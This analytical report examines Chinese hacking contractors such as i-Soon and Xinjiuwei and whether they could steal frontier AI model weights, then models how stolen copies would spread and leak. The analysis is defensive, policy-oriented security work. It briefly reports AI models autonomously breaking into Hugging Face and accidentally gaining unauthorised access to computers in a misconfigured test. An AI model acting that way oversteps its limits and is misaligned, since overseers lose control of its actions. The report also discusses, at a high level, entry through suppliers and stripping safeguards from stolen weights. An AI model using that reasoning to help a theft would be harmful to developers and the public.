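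Some contractors may have depended on one bureau and had little freedom to look for other buyers. According to Bitter Winter, an online magazine about religious freedom, SentinelOne's laboratory linked three companies and four people to Hafnium, a group that broke into many Microsoft email servers in 2021. All reportedly worked under the MSS, particularly its Shanghai branch. That would be a much narrower customer base than i-Soon's 43 bureaus, although the companies may have had other customers that investigators had not found.

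### The Knownsec leak

A much larger set of files could eventually allow a better comparison. Cimpanu (2025) reports in *Another Chinese security firm has its data leaked* that someone uploaded more than 12,000 internal documents from the Chinese security company Knownsec to GitHub in November 2025. The files disappeared before many people had copied them. The newest dated from 2023, so either someone stole them then or the leaker held back later material.

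DomainTools' *The Knownsec Leak* concludes that Knownsec had a hidden side that worked for the PLA, the MSS and other security bodies. However, DomainTools had only 65 images of documents, roughly half a percent of the total. Another security firm, Resecurity, published an analysis of the full leak.

Knownsec might be a larger version of i-Soon, with government hacking contracts behind a respectable public business. But no employees seem to have confirmed the files, as i-Soon employees did to the Associated Press, and no criminal case seems to support them independently. Until such support appears, Knownsec is a plausible further example but not good evidence of how the market works.

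### Which contractors outsiders can see

Outsiders know about these companies because something went wrong for them. Someone leaked i-Soon's files. QTFY put its own name in a Gmail address that received complaints about its attacks, including one from a healthcare organisation in August 2020. It also left parts of a botnet platform in web directories that anyone could open. Integrity controlled a botnet large enough to attract the FBI's attention.

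Careful contractors are therefore probably missing from the known cases. A company with few employees, one customer and no public advertising would leave less evidence and have fewer people who could betray it. It might also be more skilled than i-Soon and do less speculative hacking, since a satisfied customer would keep it busy. If there are many companies like this, the known cases make the market look sloppier than it is and exaggerate the number of buyers a typical company has.

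A contractor that sells to many customers is more likely to be exposed, because each buyer adds messages, accounts on a shared platform and people who know what the contractor does. A sample of exposed companies would therefore overrepresent those that sold widely, even if most contractors sold to only one bureau.

American priorities also affect which contractors are publicly known. The US investigates attacks on its own agencies and companies most closely, and it chooses which cases to publish. A contractor that hacked only police forces in Central Asia might operate for years without appearing in an American advisory. The known cases may therefore be more representative of contractors that attack the United States than of the market as a whole.

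The companies were at least exposed in different ways. An insider or intruder leaked i-Soon's internal records, whereas investigators found Xinjiuwei and Integrity mainly by tracing their attacks and servers. A feature that appears in both kinds of evidence is less likely to reflect only how the companies were discovered. One such feature is selling to several customers, which both i-Soon and Xinjiuwei did. Speculative hacking is well documented only for i-Soon, and the evidence for it at Xinjiuwei depends on how one interprets the 2024 campaign.

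Partner lists also include companies that nobody has caught. i-Soon's chats mention NoSugarTech and Qi Anxin, and the American list of Xinjiuwei's partners includes several businesses that few people outside China had heard of. These names suggest that the exposed contractors belonged to a much wider network of suppliers. What share of those suppliers stole data is not clear from the names, because many also sold ordinary security products.

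Resale is particularly hard to detect from outside. Investigators can watch emails leave a victim's network and arrive on a contractor's server, but if the contractor then copies them to a disk for a second bureau, nothing changes on the victim's network. The lack of a confirmed double sale by Xinjiuwei or Integrity is therefore only weak evidence that neither contractor made one.

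## Whether such contractors could steal AI model weights

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed AI model's weights by a Chinese contractor or anyone else. A closed model's developer keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model only through an online service. There also seems to be no public evidence that i-Soon, Xinjiuwei or Integrity ever tried to steal such weights.

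The public record could easily be incomplete. A developer might not notice that someone had copied a file, or might notice and keep quiet, as OpenAI did about a smaller theft in 2023.

### Break-ins at AI companies

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker apparently didn't reach any training data or algorithms. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, which learned of the theft from the press a year later.

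In April 2026 a handful of people used Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced it, although Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one of them did outside work for Anthropic. The group guessed where to find the model partly from information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes what looks like the same episode. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few workers at data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets a program use a model. They had access to Mythos for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and nobody took any weights.

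Small teams can also get into a leading lab from outside. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) described how three researchers connected with Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. How close such a break-in gets to the weights depends on how well the company separates them from its other systems. Two months earlier, OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. One of its founders said publicly that "all of this happened autonomously", according to DW.

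None of these cases involved a Chinese contractor. The clearest recent Chinese-linked activity was phishing aimed at people who work on AI policy. In July 2026, a group that the security firm Proofpoint calls TA419 posed as a former White House official and invited experts to join a fake "AI Policy Advisory Committee". It sent people who replied a link to a page that collected passwords. The recipients worked for universities, think tanks and law firms, although Greig (2026) is headlined *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*.

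*Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that TA419 also posed as an Anthropic employee, which isn't the same as hacking Anthropic. According to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a repost of a Reuters report, Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets and thought they suggested an interest in American policymaking "rather than technology theft alone". Proofpoint attributed the emails to China based on the group's malware, servers and choice of targets, which don't show whether a ministry or a contractor sent them.

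### Trade secrets, leaks and copied behaviour

Insiders have stolen valuable AI secrets other than weights. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. Those secrets could help a competitor train a model but, unlike weights, wouldn't give it a working one.

Weights have leaked at least twice without a break-in. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online soon after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. The following year Mistral, a French developer, said that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models. Both leaks seem to have started with copies that the developers had provided.

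Chinese AI companies have also copied American models without taking any files. In distillation, a company asks another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model has different weights but gains some of the original's abilities. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three others of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

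These companies bought subscriptions in bulk and reached the models through cloud providers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". The agencies say this broke the American companies' terms of use and made developing a frontier model much faster and cheaper. It also lets the most likely buyers of stolen weights get part of what they want without hiring a hacker.

### Attackers and security levels

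*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, ranks possible thieves by the resources they could put into a single operation and pairs each rank with a security level. A developer at level 3 can probably stop attackers in the first three ranks, but not those above.

| Rank | Attackers | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One hobbyist, several days, up to $1,000 |
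| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations, on ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, on top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

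i-Soon had about as many employees as a rank 4 operation, but many of them worked in sales, support or administration, and one of its engineers thought that only four or five people in the department could break into networks. Wu Haibo claimed revenue of about $11 million for 2021, so a $10 million operation would have used up nearly a year's income. On its own, the company probably belonged somewhere between ranks 2 and 3.

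Xinjiuwei belongs higher, since its hackers used zero-days against three US Energy Department laboratories. A contractor's rank can also change with the job. If a ministry gave i-Soon money, intercepted communications and an unknown flaw in an AI lab's equipment, the company's attack would be stronger than any it could mount alone.

The leading labs don't seem to be far ahead of such attackers. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 (cited in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully" at that level.

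According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters couldn't verify the story. But Anthropic had already conceded much of the point in its August risk report. It described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using new chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer could stop them.

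If these assessments are right, the labs' defences are only just strong enough to stop the best attack i-Soon could have carried out alone. RAND's levels describe what a developer can probably stop, so a weaker attacker could still succeed.

### Where i-Soon would have struggled

i-Soon relied mainly on phishing, and its attempts on the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Commerce Department both failed, the second partly because of multi-factor authentication. A frontier lab can be expected to have this protection too. i-Soon sold tools that sometimes got past it, but they were for Outlook and Gmail accounts. An employee's mailbox might contain plans, contacts and perhaps passwords, but it wouldn't contain the weights.

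To reach model weights, hackers would have to get from an employee's account to the servers that hold the model, which most employees have no reason to enter. They might need a previously unknown software flaw. i-Soon's own research was modest, and it apparently had no malware of its own for Linux, the usual operating system on servers that run AI models. It would probably have needed another contractor's tools.

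The size of a model's weights wouldn't in itself have been a problem for i-Soon. Its sample from the phone company in Kazakhstan was two-fifths the size of a two-terabyte model. But an AI developer might be more likely to notice or stop such a transfer than the phone company, which evidently did neither.

Because model weights are large files, a lab can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves its systems. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had begun to do this on the systems that hold its weights. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second, but about six months at one megabit per second. The labs don't publish their limits. Even a fairly generous limit would force a thief to stay hidden for longer, and i-Soon was bad at keeping access it had gained.

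A lab can't keep its weights offline, because the servers that run the model for customers need them. Rosen told the Financial Times that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can access. All of these measures could slow research, which may be why the labs haven't gone further.

### Why a better contractor might succeed

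Xinjiuwei's record is more worrying, although some accounts exaggerate it. According to ITPro's *US claims Chinese hackers breached Justice Department, Federal Reserve, NASA*, the FBI claims that QTFY, the company's hacking group, breached bodies including NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate. But The Hacker News (2026) quotes a Justice Department statement that calls them only "targets".

The 2024 campaign, in which QTFY used a single flaw against more than 300 organisations, is better evidence. If an AI lab or one of its suppliers had been running the same equipment unpatched, QTFY could have got in without singling it out. Reaching the weights from there would have been a separate and harder task.

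Hacking contractors would probably have a better chance of getting in through a lab's suppliers and staff than by attacking its systems directly. The Mythos episode shows that people on the edge of a lab's operations can have useful access, and that information stolen from one company can help an intruder at another. Earth Krahang, which may be an i-Soon team, similarly used one government's systems to attack other governments. In the known supplier incidents at Anthropic so far, outsiders gained use of a model but did not copy it.

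AI could make up for much of what an ordinary contractor lacks. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that these models could now do skilled intrusion work cheaply.

Good results in a test don't guarantee success against a real lab, which has security staff watching for intruders and can use its own best models to look for weaknesses before a contractor does.

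Real attacks, however, support the same conclusion. CBS News reported that the three researchers who broke into OpenAI used an Anthropic model. Anthropic (2026) wrote in a September report on misuse of its models that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state teams and individuals. It described cases in which a hacktivist and criminals attacked many victims at once, which would have taken a group of skilled people a year earlier. According to *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026), US officials also believe that intruders used ARTEX, an AI-powered framework, in recent break-ins involving the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department.

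Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models accidentally gained unauthorised access to other people's computers. The models were running without cyber safeguards for a test, and they gained access because someone had misconfigured the test environment.

A contractor in Chengdu wouldn't normally have a leading American model with its safeguards off. It would have to trick the public version into helping, or use a weaker model that anyone can download. Contractors will therefore tend to be some months behind the labs they might attack. But i-Soon's main handicap was that few of its staff could break into networks, and that handicap is shrinking quickly.

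Working alone, a company like i-Soon in 2022 would very likely have failed to steal a frontier model. A contractor with Xinjiuwei's skills, current AI tools and a zero-day from the state would have a real chance of stealing one from a lab that isn't fully at level 3.

### Whether the state would use a contractor

Neither the MSS nor the PLA would be likely to trust a firm like i-Soon with an operation as important as stealing an American lab's model weights. The theft could take a year, and one clumsy phishing email might lead the lab to tighten its security against all attackers, so either agency would have good reason to use its best people. i-Soon's staff discussed victims by name on WeChat and used easily guessed passwords.

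The best hackers may work for a contractor, as the attacks on the Energy Department's laboratories suggest. A ministry could also split the work, paying one company for access to a supplier's systems and leaving the rest to its own officers. i-Soon already sold access as a separate service, and a bureau wouldn't have to tell the company why it wanted it.

Contractors might also compete to steal model weights without being formally chosen for the job. Dakota Cary told Krebs on Security (2024) that the government's targeting requirements drive a competitive market of independent hackers. If an agency added AI labs to the target lists it sends out, several companies might try at once. Most would probably fail, and their attempts could alert the labs before a better team got in.

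The MSS knows what the models can do. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the ministry's head, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking abilities. Chen was writing about threats to China and didn't suggest stealing anything. Still, an intelligence service that fears such models usually wants to examine them and may want its own.

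### What a stolen model would be worth

A stolen model would lose much of its value quickly. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and writer, calculated in December 2026 that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed ones. By that measure, a thief who took three months to find a buyer would be selling a model no better than one the buyer could download for free.

Three months is a short time in this trade, where Zhou Shuai seems to have been brokering data from one American technology company seven months after the theft. Old emails can still be valuable after that long, but a model loses its lead when someone publishes a better one.

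Free models are also good enough for many of the jobs a police bureau might have. Hugging Face's investigators analysed a break-in at the company with GLM 5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, which they ran on their own computers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this also kept data from the attack inside the company. A bureau could likewise run such a model on its own computers to read stolen mailboxes, without buying anything from a hacker.

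However, an intelligence service could gain more than a three-month lead, because the labs also have private models. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had no plans to release a stronger model that it was using internally, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Benchmarks also average over many skills, so a closed model might be much more than three months ahead at one skill, such as finding software flaws.

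Unlike a subscriber, whoever holds the weights can also remove the safeguards and run the model where the developer can't monitor it. The MSS might pay a lot for that even if a free model scored nearly as well in ordinary tests.

Two terabytes of weights would fit in the memory of about 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Buying that many chips to run the model would be a major expense for a city police force but a small one for a ministry or an AI company. Serving millions of customers would take far more chips, so the stolen weights would be less useful to a company that wanted to compete with OpenAI than to an agency with a few hundred analysts.

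A model's results could sometimes be worth more than the model. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, Faisal reports. A written description of such a discovery might fit in an email attachment. i-Soon's business was stealing emails, and limits on outbound data would not stop a file that small.

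### Whether anyone would steal weights without an order

Speculative hacking suited i-Soon because phishing was cheap and dozens of bureaus might want the results. Stealing weights would be slow and expensive, and there would be few possible buyers. A company that couldn't pay its subcontractors would have risked a lot by spending months on one target no agency had asked for.

A contractor would also have trouble offering samples. A police officer could judge ten stolen emails by reading them, but not a tenth of a model's weights, which are just numbers. A salesman could instead let the customer put questions to the whole model, but the customer would then have to work out whether the model was stolen or the salesman was secretly passing the questions through a proxy to the American company's ordinary service.

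Nobody has published a price for stolen frontier weights, and i-Soon's prices are a poor guide. A better model might save an AI company far more than the price of a few hacked mailboxes, but the company could instead wait three months or continue with distillation. Using stolen weights could also expose it to sanctions and lawsuits if anyone recognised the model.

A theft that no client ordered is more likely to begin by accident. QTFY's hackers could find that one of 300 victims supplied an AI lab, or a team hired to read a researcher's emails could come across a working login. They would already have done most of the work. They could try to take the weights themselves, but it would be quicker and safer to offer the login to a ministry and let its officers take them.

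## Who would hold copies of stolen model weights

A contractor that stole a frontier model would have to store a copy, and so would everyone who bought the model from it. No such theft has been confirmed, so nobody has been able to trace a stolen frontier model from one holder to the next. We can only infer who would end up with copies by analogy, and the closest match in the contractors' known business is their trade in stolen email inboxes.

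### How a weights file differs from a mailbox

Storing each weight in one byte instead of two usually reduces a model's quality only slightly. A trillion weights then take up about one terabyte, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives roughly the same size for the top downloadable models. If a typical mailbox is five gigabytes, the 200 or so mailboxes i-Soon could open at the large American religious organisation would hold about as much data.

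A fast portable drive can copy a terabyte in about 17 minutes, but a terabyte is far too much to send over WeChat, where i-Soon's staff shared passwords. Someone would have to plug in a drive or set up a long transfer, and a careful company might notice either. Still, size alone wouldn't stop a determined employee. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) estimates that the tables the NSA may have used to break a common type of encryption would fill 60 terabytes, and suggests that one person could steal even that much.

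A bureau that rejected i-Soon's sample emails could still keep them. Someone selling stolen weights would have to demonstrate the model instead, and a bureau that turned it down would keep only the model's answers. Unsuccessful sales pitches would therefore spread weights much less than they spread emails. The exception is a customer that insists on testing the model on its own machines, which would require a full copy of the weights.

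Someone who steals an email password can keep reading new messages, but someone who steals a model's weights gets only that version and would have to break in again to get the developer's next model.

Estimates of how quickly a stolen model would lose its value vary. Raschka calculated that closed models were three months ahead of free ones, while *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the gap at about six months and predicts that it will last. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) measures a stolen model's value by the cost of training an equivalent one, which the thief avoids. That cost falls by a factor of about four each year as chips and training methods improve, so a file that would have saved its holder $100 million on the day of the theft would save about $50 million six months later and about $25 million after a year.

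A stolen model's price might fall faster than the danger it poses. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can still find it a year later if nobody has fixed it. A lower price could also attract buyers who couldn't afford the model at first, as long as it could still do something that free models couldn't.

A holder would probably run a one-terabyte model on 16 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which is two standard AI servers. Barnett notes that this is far fewer than the 10,000 or 100,000 chips developers may need to train a frontier model. Most police bureaus would still lack the chips and the engineers to get the model running.

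Many buyers would therefore have to turn to a laboratory, such as a state research institute or an AI company. A bureau that buys a model would often add two holders, itself and its laboratory, rather than the one added when it buys a mailbox.

The last difference is how a second sale affects the first buyer. If the police in Chengdu are reading a dissident's emails, they lose little when an intelligence office in Shanghai reads them too, unless that office does something that alerts the victim. A bureau that uses a stolen model only to summarise emails also loses little if the model is sold again. But a buyer that wants the model to get ahead of its competitors could lose that advantage if one of them buys it too.

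The forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that if rivals can easily steal the winning developer's weights, the winner doesn't stay ahead for long, which makes winning less valuable. An AI company that was the first to pay for a stolen model would lose its advantage in the same way if others got a copy, so it would have a much stronger reason than a police bureau to demand that nobody else get one.

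### A commissioned theft

In the simplest case, a bureau asks a contractor for a particular model. The contractor's hackers copy the weights to a server they control, check that the file is complete and deliver it to the bureau. The bureau gives it to a laboratory that has the chips to run it. The contractor, the bureau and the laboratory then each hold a copy.

The contractor would have a clear motive to keep its copy, since it could sell the file again or use it to pressure a customer that was slow to pay.

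A careful bureau could reduce the number of holders. It could buy only a working login from the contractor and have its own officers copy the weights, so the contractor never had the file. It could also leave the only copy at the laboratory and connect to the model from its own offices. But there could be more than three holders if the hackers routed the file through a rented server and forgot to wipe it, or if the laboratory made backups.

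### A speculative theft

The route is longer if nobody has ordered the model. It might start with someone outside the contractor who has a working login to an AI developer or one of its suppliers. An unnamed "close associate" of i-Soon allegedly played this part when the company sold access to foreign ministries' mailboxes. Whoever provides the login could copy the weights before passing the login on.

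The contractor then makes its own copy. While it looks for a buyer, two of its employees leave, and each takes a copy on a drive. They could try to sell it themselves, as prosecutors say Chen Cheng did with access to South Korean mailboxes after leaving i-Soon. The contractor, which has never sold a model before, asks a broker to find customers. The contractor and the broker sell the file to three bureaus, and each bureau takes it to a different laboratory.

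| Holder | Commissioned theft | Speculative theft |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the login | 0 | 1 |
| Contractor | 1 | 1 |
| Departing employees | 0 | 2 |
| Broker | 0 | 1 |
| Bureaus | 1 | 3 |
| Laboratories | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 11 |

Most of these steps have a precedent in the trade in stolen emails, but no known case includes all of them. The sale to three bureaus has the weakest precedent. In the best-documented case of one victim's data reaching more than one customer, i-Soon supplied two ministries. Prosecutors also don't say that any departing employee took a collection of stolen data with them.

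Two of the 11 might never have the file. The person who sells the password may not have used it to copy anything, and the broker could arrange the deal without handling the file. That would leave nine holders. If the three bureaus also shared one laboratory, there would be seven, although the laboratory's staff would then know that all three had bought the same model.

There could also be more than eleven holders, because each buyer could pass the weights on, just as a bureau with the source code of i-Soon's Windows malware could have given it to another bureau. ShadowPad spread to more than 13 hacking groups, though its developers apparently wanted to distribute it.

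### The chance that a copy escapes

A holder loses control of its copy if someone outside the original group gets the file, whether through a hack, a leak or an employee's private sale. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of losing control each year, independently of the others.

If each holder's copy has a 2% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance that none of three copies leaks is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94%. That leaves about a 6% chance that at least one does. In general, with n holders and a yearly chance p for each, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 11 holders at the same 2% risk, it is about 20%.

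The 2% is invented. Nobody has the data to estimate it, so only the comparison between the routes is meaningful. The table shows how that comparison changes with other values of p.

| Yearly chance for each holder | At least one loss, three holders | At least one loss, 11 holders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 19.9% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 43.1% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 68.6% |

The longer route is about 2.5 to 3.5 times as risky across this range. When p is very small, the ratio approaches 11/3, because the total risk on each route is close to the sum of the separate chances of loss.

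The risks would actually be correlated. Several bureaus might use the same storage software, so one flaw could expose all of them. This correlation lowers the chance of at least one loss, because losses tend to happen together instead of in different years. If either all the holders lose their copies or none does, the chance is 2% however many holders there are. If no two holders ever lose their copies in the same year, the chances are 6% and 22%, hardly more than if the risks were independent.

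Holders would also differ in how careful they were. Suppose the contractor, its former employees, the broker and the supplier of the login each have a 10% chance of losing the file in a year, and each bureau and laboratory has a 1% chance. The chance of at least one loss is then 12% for the commissioned route and 44% for the speculative route. Like the 2%, these percentages are invented, but they show that one careless company can add more risk than several careful bureaus, as the contractor would in the commissioned route.

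Over three years at the original 2%, the chance of a leak rises to 17% with three holders and 49% with 11. By then, if training costs keep falling fourfold each year, an equivalent model would cost one sixty-fourth as much to train. A leak in the first few months would therefore matter far more than one in the third year.

The calculation also covers only the first time a copy escapes. Whoever obtained that copy would be a new holder, perhaps with no connection to the Chinese state and no reason to keep the file secret.

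The leaks of Meta's LLaMA and an older Mistral model are consistent with the idea that more holders mean more risk, since both developers had given copies to outsiders. But the two cases are poor evidence of how likely each holder of stolen weights is to leak them, because these holders weren't hiding a theft and probably treated the files less carefully than a spy agency would.

### What a holder could do with the file

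Published work on stolen weights mostly considers cases in which either one government has a copy or anyone can get one. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government might respond to AI-related threats, includes a scenario in which a foreign state steals a powerful model from an American developer. *AI governance challenges part 3 proliferation*, from the European think tank CFG, discusses theft together with the open release of models, on the grounds that both raise similar problems for governments.

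The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also compares the risks of stolen weights to those of models that developers publish, but notes that stolen weights may come without any of the precautions. Before publishing a model, a developer can test it and remove some dangerous abilities, or decide not to release it. A thief could take a model that the developer has not yet tested or has decided to withhold.

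A thief who copied only the weights would get the model without some of its safeguards. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes separate programs that check users' questions and the model's answers in real time and block those that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

Other safeguards, such as a model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests, are part of the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip these out and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale. Anthropic also removed some material on dangerous subjects from its training data, but thinks a sophisticated holder could plausibly undo this through fine-tuning (a little further training on chosen examples). One holder with the skills to make these changes could sell the modified model to the others as an improved version.

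Banerjee writes in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that other governments might pay more than $100 million for a stolen model, but doubts that it would be worth that much if free models were only a couple of months behind. Only countries trying to build the most advanced AI themselves would be likely to want it. Banerjee doesn't expect a thief to make money by offering the model to the public, because the original developer has more chips and could charge less.

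If Banerjee is right, the market for stolen weights would be much smaller than the one for mailboxes, and a frontier model that nobody had ordered might have one buyer or none, instead of three. Once the price fell far enough, though, an ordinary bureau might buy the model for routine work.

The contractor market suggests that a handful of companies, offices and former employees in China might hold copies of stolen model weights, and some of them might not know about the others. Nobody would have published the weights, but no single person in the Chinese government could list all the copies.

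### Whether the Chinese state could control the copies

The simplest way for the state to gain control would be to take the file. The contractor's offices, employees and drives are all in China, and its main customers include the police. A company like i-Soon also needs official certificates to win contracts, so it could hardly refuse an order to hand over everything it had. The US Department of Justice says i-Soon hacked "in close coordination with" the two ministries, and that most of what it stole outside the United States went to one or the other. The department doesn't say whether the ministries checked what the company had kept.

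Officials can seize stolen weights only if they know that the file exists and who has it. They would know about the contractor if they had ordered the theft. Otherwise, they might first hear of the theft from a salesman, after other people had already copied the weights.

A ministry could also pay for exclusivity. One i-Soon client asked for this when buying access to a foreign government's offices, and a ministry would have more reason to ask for it with a model's weights. Even a small part of Banerjee's $100 million would be a huge sum for a contractor of i-Soon's size. The ministry could pay in yearly instalments and stop if another copy turned up.

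A second buyer could run a copy of the model on its own machines for years without anyone outside noticing. The payment would go to the company, so it would do little to stop an underpaid engineer from selling the file privately. A high price might even encourage this, because staff would see how much the file was worth.

The third option is to declare the model a state secret and limit who can have it. The Chinese government already seems to ration valuable hacking material. For example, i-Soon's founders thought that only some provinces received the software flaws found at the Tianfu Cup. A ministry could presumably choose which laboratories receive a model in the same way.

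The founders' chat about those flaws also suggests that such limits weaken further down the chain. According to HarfangLab, they apparently lacked the resources to turn the flaws into reliable attacks, so they decided to wait until working versions "spread". They evidently expected someone who had received the material to pass it on, and treated this as normal. Attack code does spread more easily than weights, since it is small and victims can sometimes recover it from their own computers. Still, a rule made in Beijing did not determine who would eventually have the code.

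The state would have good reasons to be stricter with a frontier model. Banerjee argues that a government is unlikely to publish a stolen model, because revealing the theft would harm its diplomatic relations. A contractor that offered the file too widely could cause the same harm. The AI developer might also learn of the theft and improve its security, making the next model harder for the ministry to steal.

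The bureaus, however, operate independently. A bureau that had bought a stolen model might not report it to Beijing, since the ministry could take the model away or give it to a rival office. Two bureaus from different ministries could have the same file without knowing that the other had it, and no official below the national leadership would have authority over both.

A contractor with enough chips could also offer a stolen model as a hosted service, as i-Soon did with its email platform. The three bureaus could then use the model without needing the file or a laboratory. There would be five holders instead of 11: the supplier of the login, the contractor, the two former employees and the broker. At the invented rate of 2% per holder, the yearly chance of a loss would be about 10%. The state would have fewer copies to look for, but all five holders would be outside the government, so no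 copy would be in official custody.

A contractor might also let other hackers use the model. According to the FBI, CISA, NSA and partners, hackers whom Integrity Technology Group enabled worked with repositories of hacking tools. A model good at finding software flaws would be a natural addition to such a repository, and anyone who could download from it could get a copy of the weights.

i-Soon's own leak is the most direct evidence that a contractor can lose important files. The leaker published very little of the data i-Soon had stolen from others but may have taken more, so a weights file would not necessarily have been safe there.

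Government custody isn't always safer. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published about a gigabyte of the NSA's attack code, as *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* describes. The files included EternalBlue, which let attackers take over Windows computers remotely. Other hackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded about $300 in bitcoin to unlock them. WannaCry hit FedEx, Renault and the German railways, and some British hospitals had to turn patients away.

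The NSA lost control of EternalBlue and other hacking tools, even though it had far more experience of keeping secrets than i-Soon and strong reasons to protect the tools. A Chinese ministry that seized every copy of a stolen model could lose it too. However, EternalBlue was tiny and worked on ordinary computers. Most of the criminals who could use it could not have run a one-terabyte model without renting or stealing access to suitable chips.

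The Chinese state could probably limit a model stolen on commission to a few holders if it chose a reliable contractor and took the matter seriously from the start. If nobody had ordered the theft, the state's control would depend on how soon an official heard about it. A frontier model is valuable and unusual enough that officials would probably hear quickly, so an estimate of 11 holders is more likely to be too high than too low. But officials who found out after the first two or three sales would have to rely on the sellers to tell them about every copy.

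### After a theft

If a contractor working for the Chinese state steals a model, the developer can't assume that the model will stay with that state. The contractor might sell it to another government, or a former employee might sell it to criminals. Even if investigators proved that a ministry was behind the theft, they would still have to look for copies at the bureau that ordered it and among the contractor's suppliers, brokers and recently departed employees.

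Anthropic recommends that the developer of a model able to help produce exceptionally destructive biological or chemical weapons make a strong case that stolen weights won't make such an attack significantly more likely. It suggests that this would probably require security at about RAND's level 4, depending on how capable the most plausible attackers are. Where contractors sell what they steal, the developer also has to consider misuse by groups that lack the skill to steal the weights but have the money to buy them.

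Negotiating for the file's destruction would be very difficult. Barnett, writing about governments that check on one another, expects the development of a dangerous model to be almost impossible to reverse. He argues that once other states know the model exists, it may be impossible to prove to them that every copy is gone, even if it is. A model stolen by contractors would be a harder case, because the government promising to delete it might not know everyone who had a copy. Beijing could order every bureau to wipe its copy and announce in good faith that the model was gone, while a former employee still had it on a drive at home.

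Monitoring hardware would not help much in finding stolen copies. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easier to detect someone training a new model. But a stolen model is already trained, and it could run on two servers, which are easy to hide. Governments would have to find every small group of chips that could run it, including smuggled chips with no official records and chips on military sites that states may refuse to open to inspectors.

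Banerjee suggests that a developer could identify stolen copies of its model by training it to respond in an unusual way to a secret phrase, then trying that phrase on any suspicious model that appeared online. This would expose a thief who offered the model to the public, but it would not find a copy on a state laboratory's private network, which the developer could not query.

The developer would still have its own copy, which might be its best way to limit the damage. It could use the model to search for the same software flaws that a thief might find, and warn the owners of the software. To do this in time, it would have to assume that several groups might already have the weights, and quickly tell governments and other companies about the theft. Keeping quiet, as OpenAI did about its 2023 break-in, would be a mistake after a theft of weights.

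A developer has to take most measures for keeping a model under control before the weights are stolen. *AI Security Priorities* proposes keeping weights in purpose-built devices whose hardware protects them. Such a device would be simpler than an ordinary AI chip, so engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of its design worked as intended. If the device kept hackers from copying the weights, a contractor that broke into the developer's network could at most use the model until the developer shut it out.
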